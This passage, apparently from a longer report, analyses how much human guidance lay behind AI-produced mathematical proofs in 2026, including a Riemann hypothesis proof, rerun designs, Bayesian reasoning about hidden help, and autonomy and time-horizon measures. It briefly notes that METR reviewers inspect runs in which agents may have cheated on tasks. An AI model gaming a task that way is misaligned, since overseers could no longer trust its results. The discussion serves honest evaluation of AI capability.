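Persiflage suggests that Alpöge has perhaps been better than any other individual at getting new theorems out of AI, but that some of his success surely comes from access to better models and more computing power, a factor both sides tend to leave out. If so, some of what looks like the effect of expert guidance was really the effect of the resources he had as an employee. A different number theorist with the same access might have done as well, or might have spent six weeks on the wrong analogy.

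### The proof as a milestone for AI

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably their hardest mental work. He compares it to Move 37, which startled professional Go players when the program AlphaGo played it in 2016. Nobody was advising AlphaGo during that game, so the comparison suits the steps that left Alpöge in awe better than the whole proof.

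Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". In the post that Mowshowitz reprints, he likens the news to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade, though the same production line might reach it. He expects the methods to work for anything that can be tested definitively, including improvements to AI.

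Yudkowsky also makes a good point about selection. After earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easier than they looked. People had named the Riemann hypothesis as the test long before anyone passed it, so nobody could have chosen it afterwards for being easy. This doesn't settle how much Alpöge mattered.

Yudkowsky's warning doesn't really depend on Claude having worked alone. A method that requires one expert for six weeks could speed up AI research a great deal, since AI companies employ plenty of experts. So he could be right to worry even if Marcus is right about who proved the theorem. Williams also mentions the possibility that the skill does not carry over far beyond mathematics and coding, which no amount of detail about Alpöge's role would rule out.

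### Running it again from three starting points

Running the same version of Claude again without Alpöge would directly test whether it needed him. One group of runs would receive only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. A second group would also receive the toy setting, including Alpöge's simpler proof and the two ideas he wanted to combine. A third would receive all of this and his choice of analogy. Every run would have the same computing budget, and Lean would check the proofs.

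| Bare statement | Toy setting | Chosen analogy | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Alpöge's later guidance mattered too, or the original attempt was lucky |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Claude needed him to choose the analogy |
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Claude needed the toy setting but could find the analogy itself |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Claude could have done it alone, and he saved it time |

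The budget should cover everything Alpöge and Claude used, including the dead ends. Otherwise the runs from the bare statement would have to do more work with less computing than the original. All the runs should have the literature as it stood on 6 October, including OpenAI's release, because Alpöge had it too. A further group of runs without the release would show how much the proof depended on OpenAI's model.

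Every run also needs the same encouragement. Claude can be very pessimistic about this problem. Mowshowitz reports that when the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked it about the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and said that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. A model with that opinion might give up after an afternoon, and the experiment would then measure its confidence. A simple program could send the same "keep going" message whenever a run stopped.

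The hints are harder to get right, because anyone who writes them now knows how the proof goes and could easily make them more helpful than Alpöge's messages were. It would be safer to restore the saved conversation as it stood on chosen dates, say 9 October and 20 October, and let Claude carry on from there without him. Comparing the results from each date would also show roughly when his help stopped mattering.

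Even a careful version would leave some doubt. If 20 runs from the bare statement all failed, Claude's chance of success could still be as high as about 14%, because a system with that chance fails 20 times in a row about one time in 20. Sixty runs that each used as many tokens as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search would cost about $390 million at public prices, which nobody will pay to settle an argument about credit.

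A simpler test could examine only the choice of analogy. Researchers could give Claude the toy setting and ask it, a few hundred times, for its ten most promising ways of carrying the argument over to whole numbers. If chains of theta lifts hardly ever appear, Alpöge's guidance probably supplied something Claude would have struggled to find. If they appear in half the lists, he contributed at most the recognition of the right item. Either test needs a model that hasn't trained on the proof, so Anthropic would be wise to keep a copy of the one he used.

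Runs that start from the chosen analogy seem likely to succeed at least some of the time, since Alpöge was already working outside his expertise for much of that stretch. It is much harder to predict whether runs that start from the bare statement would succeed. Marcus's claim that current AI could not have done it is only a guess, though a reasonable one.

### Is an unread proof a discovery?

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think there is less to argue about, because they doubt that Claude and Alpöge produced a proof in the sense that matters. They begin *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* with what makes proofs special. Scientists usually have to trust other people's measurements, but anyone with enough training can, in principle, go through a proof and see for themselves that the theorem is true. This is possible because people can grasp the ideas in a proof and pass them on.

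Mathematicians' written proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes. The usual defence is that someone could convert them into complete formal proofs, so many people regard the formal version as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the flood of AI-generated formal proofs is a reason to choose a different ideal, in which a proof is intelligible, can be shared and gives people insight. Seventeen million lines of formal proof that nobody has read do not meet that standard.

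They are right that something is missing. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to promote Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge wrote that he had only taken a step and was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

But "empty" goes too far. Yates notes that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". People understand those proofs. On 20 November the conclusions of all these results became theorems, so it would be strange to say that nobody had discovered anything. Alpöge and Claude discovered that the hypothesis is true and found a way for a computer to confirm it. An explanation that people can follow would be a further discovery.

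Anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the check rather than take Alpöge's word for it, and dozens of people did. They are trusting hardware and several independently written programs, which is closer to trusting a telescope than a colleague. De Toffoli and Duede could correctly reply that running a checker doesn't help anyone understand the ideas, which is a good reason to keep working on the proof.

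Intelligibility is also a flawed test. A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that claimed to prove the generalised hypothesis with no AI at all. People could read this draft, unlike Alpöge's manuscript, which was correct. The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad had been studying Masullo's draft closely for months, and Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. Then about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, McBurnett reports, and showed that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

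A proof that no one has read can also be read later. Experts had already worked through the quasi-Riemann proof by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine, but that proof was only 199 pages long. People have had to start by shortening Alpöge's proof. Besides the shortened Lean version, there is a 265-page guide that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed Claude, Codex and Gemini in writing. The guide is unfinished, and Rubinstein is frank about how much is missing. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language and proves none of them outright. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University has produced a 73-page account that lists the steps taken on trust.

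The company Axiom extended the method to families of other number systems within ten days, although its result still depends on three published theorems. Evidently a person or an AI system had understood enough of the argument to reuse it.

McBurnett quotes Terence Tao, who wants mathematicians to care less about who proves something first and more about whether it has been "given its right proof rather than its first proof". That would be a good outcome for De Toffoli and Duede too, and it may come sooner than their worries suggest.

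Their objection is mostly separate from the dispute about autonomy, since it would apply just as well if Alpöge had written all 17 million lines by hand. But understanding the proof would also help with that dispute, because hardly anyone can now tell which steps were difficult. Once number theorists have a version they can follow, they could list the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, as Timothy Gowers did for the unit distance proof. They could then compare that list with the messages Alpöge sent Claude during those six weeks.

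## Which kinds of help weaken the evidence

People chose the problem in all six cases, but their involvement after that ranged from almost nothing to a great deal. In the table, "AI" means that the system did the work or made its own decisions, and "undisclosed" means that the public accounts give too little detail to tell. First Proof has two rows because DeepMind and OpenAI handled it so differently.

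| Case | Problem choice | Strategy | Steering | Selection | Checking | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős search (the four new results) | Human | AI | AI | Both | Both | Both |
| First Proof, DeepMind | Human | AI | AI | Both | Both | AI |
| First Proof, OpenAI | Human | Both | Both | Human | Both | Both |
| Unit distance | Human | AI | AI | Undisclosed | Both | Both |
| Navier–Stokes | Human | Both | Both | Both | AI | Undisclosed |
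| October release (ordinary results) | Human | AI | AI | Undisclosed | AI for about 42%, otherwise undisclosed | AI |
| Riemann hypothesis | Human | Both | Both | Undisclosed | Both | Both |

The cases differ in the strategy and steering columns. Aletheia's results, the unit distance proof and, by OpenAI's account, the ordinary results in the October release had no human help at either stage, while people took part in both stages of the two Millennium proofs. People would probably have joined in on the Millennium problems even if the AI didn't need help, because the most famous problems are the ones that experts most want to work on and companies most want to solve. The difference therefore doesn't show that harder theorems need more human help.

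Selection is the worst documented stage, and public accounts of AI results may be thin in general. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compared such accounts for 11 problems, including Navier–Stokes and unit distance, with 58 human-written papers on the same problems. The human papers scored 1.18 standard deviations higher for explaining mathematical methods and 0.72 higher for stating assumptions and limits. This is only indirect evidence that AI companies say too little about human help, because the scores are based on word patterns and the methods score does not cover prompts.

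### Why people argue over the label

An AI company can sell customers the system that produced an autonomous proof, but an assisted proof also depended on an expert, whom customers would have to find elsewhere. Feng and colleagues, most of whom work for Google DeepMind, write that promoters of AI have "obvious incentives" to exaggerate its mathematical abilities. They add that such claims often spread through social media and bypass the journals.

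Publicity gives mathematicians their own reason to overstate the AI's part, a motive the same paper calls "somewhat perverse". A modest theorem normally interests a few dozen specialists, but it may reach the newspapers if an AI helped to prove it. The mathematicians DeepMind consulted wanted standard records of AI use partly to stop people from advertising their use of AI for attention.

Academic credit creates the opposite incentive. Guo would credit people only for indispensable input, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or reformulation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility for the mathematics. An author whose colleagues judge her by that rule has a reason to describe her reformulation as decisive and the AI's calculations as routine.

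Prizes make the question more awkward. Erdős offered $500 for the unit distance problem, and Thomas Bloom notes in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues that the offer covered a disproof as well as a proof. Bloom concludes that the AI has "solved a $500 Erdős problem", but no person has an obvious claim to the money. Whether somebody contributed something essential matters much more for a Millennium problem, which carries a $1 million prize. Journals also need a named person to answer for mistakes, even if that person found none of the proof.

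Someone who works for an AI company and also wants credit as a mathematician has reasons both to overstate and to understate the AI's contribution. Nobody can correct exactly for these motives when reading a public statement, so it is more reliable to ask what an outsider could infer from the result if every statement about it were honest.

### What a success is evidence for

Suppose we want to know whether a system can solve problems of a certain kind alone. To make this precise, say that a capable system solves such a problem in half of its unguided attempts, while an incapable one does so in only one attempt in a hundred, by luck. We then learn that the system has solved one. By Bayes' rule,

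new odds that it is capable = old odds × P(success if capable) / P(success if not capable).

The final fraction, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the evidence is. If nobody helped, the ratio is 0.5/0.01 = 50. A sceptic who began with a 20% belief that the system was capable, or odds of 1 to 4, would have odds of 12.5 to 1 after the success, which is a belief of about 93%.

Now suppose that an expert gave the system a decisive hint. The capable system would succeed slightly more often, say 60% of the time, and the incapable one far more often, say 30%. The ratio falls to 0.6/0.3 = 2, and the same sceptic ends up only 33% confident that the system is capable. The result is much weaker evidence than before that the system could have proved the theorem alone, though the theorem is just as true and important.

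Help weakens the evidence when it raises an incapable system's chance of success by a larger proportion than a capable system's. Suppose the capable system's chance is 0.5 and the incapable system's is 0.01, a ratio of 50. Encouragement might raise these chances to 0.7 and 0.014, which would leave the ratio at 50. But if a person supplies every difficult step, both systems will almost always succeed, and the ratio will fall close to 1.

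An undisclosed stage can also weaken the evidence, as the same calculation shows. Suppose a company publishes a proof but not its prompts, and we think there is a 10% chance that the prompts contained the decisive hint. A capable system's chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.51, and an incapable system's is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.039. The ratio drops from 50 to about 13, even though there was probably no hint. Publishing the prompts would restore the lost evidence with almost no effort.

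Training data can weaken the evidence even more. If there is a 10% chance that a forgotten paper contains the solution, and any system that had read the paper would reproduce it, the ratio falls to about 5. This is one reason to give less weight to a solution of a minor Erdős problem that nobody had studied closely. The concern applies much less to the unit distance conjecture, because so many people had worked on it that somebody would probably have noticed an old solution.

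Help that comes after a complete proof, such as the editing of the unit distance argument, doesn't weaken the evidence of what AI can do. Checking doesn't either, if it only sorts finished proofs into right and wrong.

### Attempts that nobody mentions

Selection weakens the evidence without changing a word of the prompt or the proof. If a system succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose that a company makes N attempts and announces a success without mentioning the failures:

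| Attempts | Capable system succeeds at least once | Incapable system succeeds at least once | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 10 |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 500 | Nearly 100% | 99.3% | 1.0 |

If the company made a hundred attempts, its announcement is slightly weaker evidence than a proof produced with the decisive hint. If it made five hundred, the announcement provides no evidence of which kind of system the company has, because either kind would have produced something to announce.

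Reporting the failures changes the inference. If a company reports one success in ten attempts, the evidence counts against the capable system by a factor of about nine, because a system with an even chance each time would rarely fail nine times out of ten. So it matters that OpenAI said how many problems its model had tried for the October release.

The formula treats attempts as independent, but real problems differ in difficulty. On First Proof, one version of Aletheia solved four of the ten problems and the other solved five. Independent attempts with those success rates would together have solved seven on average. The two versions together solved six, because neither returned an answer to the four hardest. When attempts tend to fail on the same problems, extra attempts help less than the table suggests.

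In another case, the assumption that runs are independent is nearly right. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google scaffold of the same name and tests it on 300 theorem-proving tasks from computer science papers. The scaffold solved 54% of the tasks with one Gemini model and 55% with another. Together, the two runs solved 77.3% of the tasks, close to the 79% expected if the runs were independent.

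A second run helps only if there is a way to pick the correct proof. Lin and colleagues had an AI model write eight critiques of the first proof, and submitted that proof if at least five critiques judged it correct and the second proof otherwise. This rule raised the score to 71%, most of the possible gain, without a mathematician reading anything. An automated grader marked the proofs, so the exact percentages may be off, but choosing between finished proofs evidently doesn't always require an expert.

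Choosing the problem is harder to account for. Feng and colleagues say that successes are rare and that a good intuition for what AI can do may be important for finding them. A mathematician could look through a hundred open problems, pick the only one that suits a weak system, and have the system solve it on the first attempt. She could truthfully report one success in one attempt, but her report would not show the 99 problems she passed over. The remedy is to settle the list of problems before anyone knows which ones suit the system, as First Proof's organisers did, or to try every problem on somebody else's list, as DeepMind did with the Erdős database.

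### Help that computing power could replace

Suppose an expert tells the system which of k routes to a proof will work, and each route takes the same amount of compute to try. If the system could have listed those routes itself and recognised when one succeeded, it could have found the proof without her by using at most k times as much compute.

Timothy Gowers measures a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need, and his measure allows for this kind of search. In the unit distance companion paper by Alon and colleagues, he notes that an expert never strictly needs a hint of b bits, because she can try every sequence of b bits instead. So he suggests measuring difficulty by something like 2^b + t, where t is the time it takes to reconstruct the proof once she has the hints. A 3-bit hint replaces a search through 8 possibilities, and a 10-bit hint replaces a search through 1,024.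 A 30-bit hint is only about four characters of text, but it replaces a search through about a billion possibilities.

A claim that more computing could have replaced the human help should include an estimate of the cost. At public rates, the tokens that OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million. Trying ten approaches at that scale would cost at most $65 million, which a large AI company could pay, but trying a thousand would cost up to $6.5 billion, which nobody would spend on a theorem.

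How surprising a hint is matters as well as how long it is, so Gowers would count the hint to look for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture as more than one bit. If experts thought the conjecture had a 5% chance of being false, the hint would carry log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits. The same hint would help a machine much less if the machine already divided its effort equally between proof and disproof, since the hint would at most halve its search. The value of a hint depends on what the recipient would otherwise have tried, so advice that would greatly help a human might hardly help an AI.

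More computing can't replace an idea that the system never generates. If Claude would never have thought of moving from Alpöge's toy setting to chains of theta lifts, a thousand runs would only have explored other ideas. More computing also can't replace a judgement that the system has no reliable way to check. Aletheia gave technically correct answers to the wrong version of 50 Erdős problems. Running it for longer would have produced more such answers, because its checker couldn't test whether an answer addressed the problem Erdős meant. Lean removes much of this difficulty once somebody has written the right formal statement, because it can then verify a proof without human judgement.

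Gowers thinks progress would stall only if AI were, for some fundamental reason, much less efficient than people at exploring possible hints. He saw no obvious sign of this in the model's reasoning, though he acknowledged that each step might have involved a lot of hidden work.

### Three tests

We can rarely tell from a transcript which kind of help an expert gave. Experiments are better, and three would settle most disputes.

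The most direct test is to remove the help, as in the reruns suggested for the Riemann proof, and let the system use more computing to make up for the missing advice. Researchers need to choose a threshold before they start. For example, they might call a result autonomous if at least one in ten unguided runs succeeds with up to ten times the original amount of computing. A single success would show that the help wasn't necessary. Researchers would need 29 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is below one in ten.

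Based on Leech and colleagues' estimate of the original cost, 29 such runs would cost roughly $29,000 to $290,000 for a typical result in the October release. The same test for Navier–Stokes could cost nearly $1.9 billion. The labels on famous theorems are therefore the hardest to test, and a company that wants to show what its system can do alone would do better to test a few dozen ordinary results.

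An easier experiment is to replace the expert with somebody who knows no mathematics, or with a short program. The replacement can restart the system, tell it to continue and approve its requests, but can't suggest a lemma. If the system still succeeds, the expert's knowledge was not essential, though the routine help may have been.

Anthropic came close to running this test by accident when Claude found its new bound on the share of zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, the staff member who sent the encouraging messages, is not a mathematician, and Anthropic says he left the mathematical choices to the model. A program could have sent nearly all of his messages. The failed first run went through 650 ideas, and the two runs together used 31 million output tokens.

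The mathematicians who validated the result joined afterwards, so their help didn't weaken the evidence. The record is also unusually good. A document that Anthropic published alongside the result uses the complete logs to describe 54 hours of conversation between one human and one coordinating copy of Claude. It corrects two misattributions in the coordinator's later summaries. The timeline of the Riemann proof may contain similar errors, because Claude compiled it itself.

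The third experiment is to repeat the original run with all the same help. Without it, the other two are hard to interpret. If the expert and the system together succeed only once in 20 attempts, a failed run without the expert is almost no evidence of her importance.

*Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a test built from puzzles that people had posted online, shows how unstable a single result can be. The researchers ran two models twice on 215 puzzles with identical prompts. Total accuracy moved by at most 1.4 percentage points, but between 9 and 13 puzzles changed from right to wrong, and about as many changed from wrong to right. Such changes barely affect a success rate over hundreds of problems, but when the only result is a proof of one celebrated theorem, readers can't tell whether the model got lucky or could prove it reliably.

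Lin and colleagues roughly repeated the unit distance search after OpenAI announced its proof. They ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in their own scaffold, without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the system produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof, including towers of number fields. If a different company's model can find the same route, OpenAI's result is less likely to have been a fluke.

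The run used a different model and scaffold, so it was not a strict repeat. The draft's title also calls it "a constructive lower bound". If the researchers had asked for a lower bound, the model could have inferred from the wording that a counterexample was worth looking for. The researchers describe the draft as "pursuing" the result, which is weaker than saying the draft proves it. So the run is good evidence that another model can find the strategy, and weaker evidence that it can complete the proof.

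### What happened when researchers took the help away

The largest experiment of this kind covers science in general. In *ASI-Bench*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 60 research projects from 11 fields, including mathematics. Each project came in several versions with the same goal, data and scoring but different amounts of advice. In one project, on a two-dimensional physical system, the fullest version supplied the governing equation and a procedure for solving it. The next named only the type of equation and suitable numerical approaches, and the third gave no method. A final version added irrelevant information as a distraction.

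| Advice given | Average of 18 systems | GPT-5.6 Sol, less reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, more reasoning | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.91 | 62.75 | 71.78 | 72.29 |
| Method named | 29.10 | 42.96 | 49.57 | 45.80 |
| None | 26.62 | 40.86 | 51.60 | 40.70 |
| None, plus distractions | 26.99 | 40.74 | 50.41 | 42.39 |

Removing all the advice lowered the systems' scores by 24.29 points on average. About 90% of that drop came when the systems lost the detailed procedure but were still told which method to use. Removing the name of the method lowered scores by only another 2.48 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a method into a working procedure, and that choosing the method is a smaller one.

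These results don't show that Alpöge's choice of analogy was worth little. Naming a method can't help a system much if it can't carry the method out, and that seems to have been a common problem here. The tasks also come from existing science, where the right method may be easy to guess, whereas the obvious methods have already failed on a famous open problem. The models are from the summer of 2026, and later ones may have different limits.

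The two columns for GPT-5.6 Sol show that more computing can replace some advice. The model scored 42.96 with the method named and less reasoning, and 51.60 with no advice and more reasoning, which raised the cost of a full run from about $684 to $1,550. The extra reasoning more than made up for not being told the method's name, but not for lacking the procedure. With the procedure, the model scored 62.75 even with less reasoning.

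A partial hint can also make AI systems use more tokens than no hint at all. On average, the systems used 4.35 million tokens per task with the full procedure, about 5.4 million with no advice, and 6.91 million with only the method's name. Zhou and colleagues suggest that agents given only the name committed to one approach but still had to work out all the details.

Another group later added to these tasks a simulated researcher who could pass on some of the advice about methods. Although the advice was optional, *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) states that the resulting score "does not measure autonomous performance". It would help if companies also didn't describe a run as autonomous when an expert was available, because the logs might show that she said little but not whether her advice was decisive.

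Researchers have also removed the scaffold to see whether the model alone deserves the credit or the model and scaffold together. This is a slightly different question from how much people helped, because general instructions that people wrote in advance count as part of the system. With about twice the computing, Gemini Deep Think, which uses the same base model as Aletheia, solved 8 of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly.

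That comparison probably exaggerates what the scaffold adds. The 13 problems are the ones Aletheia solved in its original run, so it would probably miss some of them in a second. On First Proof, one version of Aletheia solved only three of the five problems that the other had solved, about the same proportion as 8 out of 13. Without a repeat of the original run, we can't separate the scaffold's effect from ordinary variation.

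The results on Aletheia's research papers are more informative. Feng and colleagues report that Deep Think, using a similar amount of computing, failed on all three of the eigenweight questions and on the more important of the two questions about independence polynomials. It reproduced the proof about arithmetic volumes, essentially reproduced the generalised Erdős result, and found an adequate but weaker bound for the computer scientists. So the simpler system did the AI's part of both papers graded H and one of the two graded C, but failed on the only research paper graded A. These are still single runs on problems chosen because Aletheia had done well on them.

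In Lin and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30.3% of the theorem-proving tasks by itself and 54.0% inside their scaffold. Gemini 3.1 Deep Think, which explores several ideas at once on its own, solved 52.0% without the scaffold. This suggests much of the scaffold's benefit comes from longer, parallel thinking, which a company can buy, and less from any mathematical advice in the instructions.

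Studies have found that hints sometimes help a lot and sometimes hurt. *Puzzling-Bench* included 40 puzzles that came with hints from their writers. Without the hints, accuracy on these puzzles fell by 10.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15 for Claude Opus 5.5. Nearly all of the loss came from puzzles with two or more hints, where accuracy fell by 23.5 and 26.3 points. A single hint changed accuracy by at most 4.8 points. The puzzle writers knew the answers, unlike Alpöge, so their hints should be more useful than an expert's guesses about an open problem.

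Hints can also hinder a model. *MathAdv* (2026) gave advice in ordinary language to models writing Lean proofs, and suggests that such advice can help general-purpose models but interfere with ones trained specifically to prove theorems. So an expert's involvement in a successful run did not necessarily make success more likely.

The timing of advice may matter more than its length. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tried three hints on three Claude models, using physics tasks scored by how well each model's stated ranges fitted the truth. One hint made no detectable difference to any model's score, and another helped only the strongest model. The third, which the researchers wrote after reading transcripts of the models' attempts, improved all three models' scores by factors of 1.6 to 2.5 and also worked on new tasks. An expert who steers a proof has the same advantage over someone who wrote general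 instructions beforehand, because she can learn from where the system goes wrong, as Alpöge could from 41 days of Claude's attempts.

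## What autonomy says about AI outperforming people at valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An assisted proof of a famous theorem doesn't obviously show that a system meets either half of that definition. If Marcus is right that Claude needed Alpöge to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the proof isn't evidence of a highly autonomous system. Even a fully autonomous proof would cover only a tiny part of the work people are paid for.

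OpenAI now puts less weight on the term. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles, published in April, that focus more on the present and on who holds power. But the old definition is still a useful standard because it covers both how a system compares with people across the whole economy and how much help it gets.

### Definitions with and without autonomy

The main scale in DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework leaves out autonomy. It grades systems by how well they perform and on how wide a range of tasks. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises it, a general system is "Competent" if it matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it beats everyone. The paper gives the Go program AlphaGo as an example of a narrow system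 that counts as a Virtuoso.

The framework has a separate scale for autonomy, which describes how people and the system work together. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, credits DeepMind for this, because anyone who applies the framework knows exactly what role autonomy plays. But to grade Claude's performance in number theory, somebody still has to decide whether to test Claude alone or Claude with Alpöge, and the grades could be very different.

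In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from a system's capability. (Kevin Feng is not the Feng who led the Aletheia project.) Their five levels describe the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A company could sell the same coding agent in two versions, one that asks permission before every command and one that reports back when it has finished.

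They are right that close supervision doesn't show that a system needs it, since a company can make a capable system wait for approval. But leaving a weak system alone doesn't make it autonomous, because it will fail more often. So "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's charter makes most sense as a claim about what a system could do unsupervised, however its owner chooses to run it. On that reading, the steering by OpenAI's staff during the Navier–Stokes search counts against the agents only if they needed it.

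### Does a system that needs a guide qualify?

A system that needs an expert guide fails the charter's definition for two reasons. First, it isn't highly autonomous. Second, guiding is also valuable work. Choosing an approach, noticing that it has gone wrong and deciding when to give up are a large part of what senior researchers do, and people still outperform a system that can't do these things.

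People who can guide a proof are also scarce. The timeline of the Riemann proof covers 41 days, and at that pace someone working on one theorem at a time could guide about nine a year, however many computers were available. If Claude needed no guide, the number of theorems would depend only on computing power. This seems to me the best reason to include autonomy in the definition, since a company that makes more copies of a system can't also copy the expert who guides it.

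People in ordinary jobs get direction too, and it isn't taken as a sign that they are incapable. A supervisor often gives a doctoral student a problem and a few ideas for solving it. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A fair test would allow an AI system as much direction as a person in the same job normally gets. Posing a question is ordinary management, so the unit distance proof passes this test easily. Six weeks of guidance from a leading number theorist is more than most employees can expect, though perhaps not more than a co-author would provide.

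This reply works well for the intern's job but not for the supervisor's, since an AI could outperform every intern and still do the supervisor's job worse than people do. OpenAI's post adds that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues object to the whole standard. They argue that intelligence is social and relational, so the vision of autonomous machines outperforming people rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence and leads developers to neglect systems that help people cooperate. This is a serious argument about what companies should build, but an employer can't use it to judge whether a particular system can do a job without help, which is a factual question even if autonomy is a bad goal.

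An assisted system could also have enormous economic effects without ever meeting the definition. If AI did 90% of the work on each project in almost no time, an expert who still guided every project could finish ten times as many. At 99%, she could finish a hundred times as many.

AI may not need a human guide for long. On the Manin constant conjecture, a better scaffold was enough to replace GPT-6 Astra's human guides, though mathematics may be an unusually favourable case.

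### Why proofs are unusual work

The Riemann hypothesis has meant the same thing since 1859, but a client who orders a website may change her mind when she sees the first draft, and part of the job is to work out what she wanted. Aletheia had similar trouble even in mathematics, where it misread some Erdős problems.

Failed proofs also waste little except computing time. An unreliable system can keep trying, and Lean can pick out the one attempt that works. A freelance designer can't work this way, because a client would leave long before receiving 299 bad logos and then a good one.

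Whether AI outperforms people at this work depends on how long its answers take to check. If an expert had needed two hours to check each of the 200 Aletheia answers that mathematicians graded, the checking would have taken about 31 hours for each of the 13 useful ones. Many experts could have solved an easy problem themselves in that time.

Easy checking also helps companies train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, has driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding because a computer can mark the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, notes that the method is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction.

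Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results. When they asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

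One round of rejected papers shows a gap but can't show that it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. Other evidence also suggests a gap. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, recently asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

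Mathematics also involves judgements that can't be checked quickly, such as whether an analogy will lead to a proof. In the Riemann case, a person chose the analogy. But a quick test of the final result can make up for poor judgement along the way, because a system can try many directions and keep whichever one produces a proof. In a field without such a test, a system's bad choices may never be discovered.

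An autonomous proof is good evidence that AI can do other work with a fixed goal and results that are easy to test, such as making a program run faster. It is much weaker evidence that AI can manage, teach or do most research. Even scientific tasks with clear scoring can be difficult for AI without help. On ASI-Bench, scores fell sharply once researchers removed the detailed procedure.

### Time horizons

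The best-known measure of what AI can do without help is METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the professionals took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The tasks have criteria that a computer can score, and human reviewers look at runs in which the agent may have cheated.

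A time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, in hours of human work, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since people could divide the problems among themselves. By that rule, OpenAI's October release is hundreds of separate tasks, however long mathematicians would have needed for all of them.

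Time horizons have grown faster than at least one well-informed forecaster expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. By March, Cotra (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026) thought this forecast was much too conservative. METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks.

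METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models are quickly getting better at the skills that AI research requires, and that these skills are becoming more difficult to measure. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of these tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would match Cotra's 80th percentile, though on a different set of tasks.

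A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can do doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

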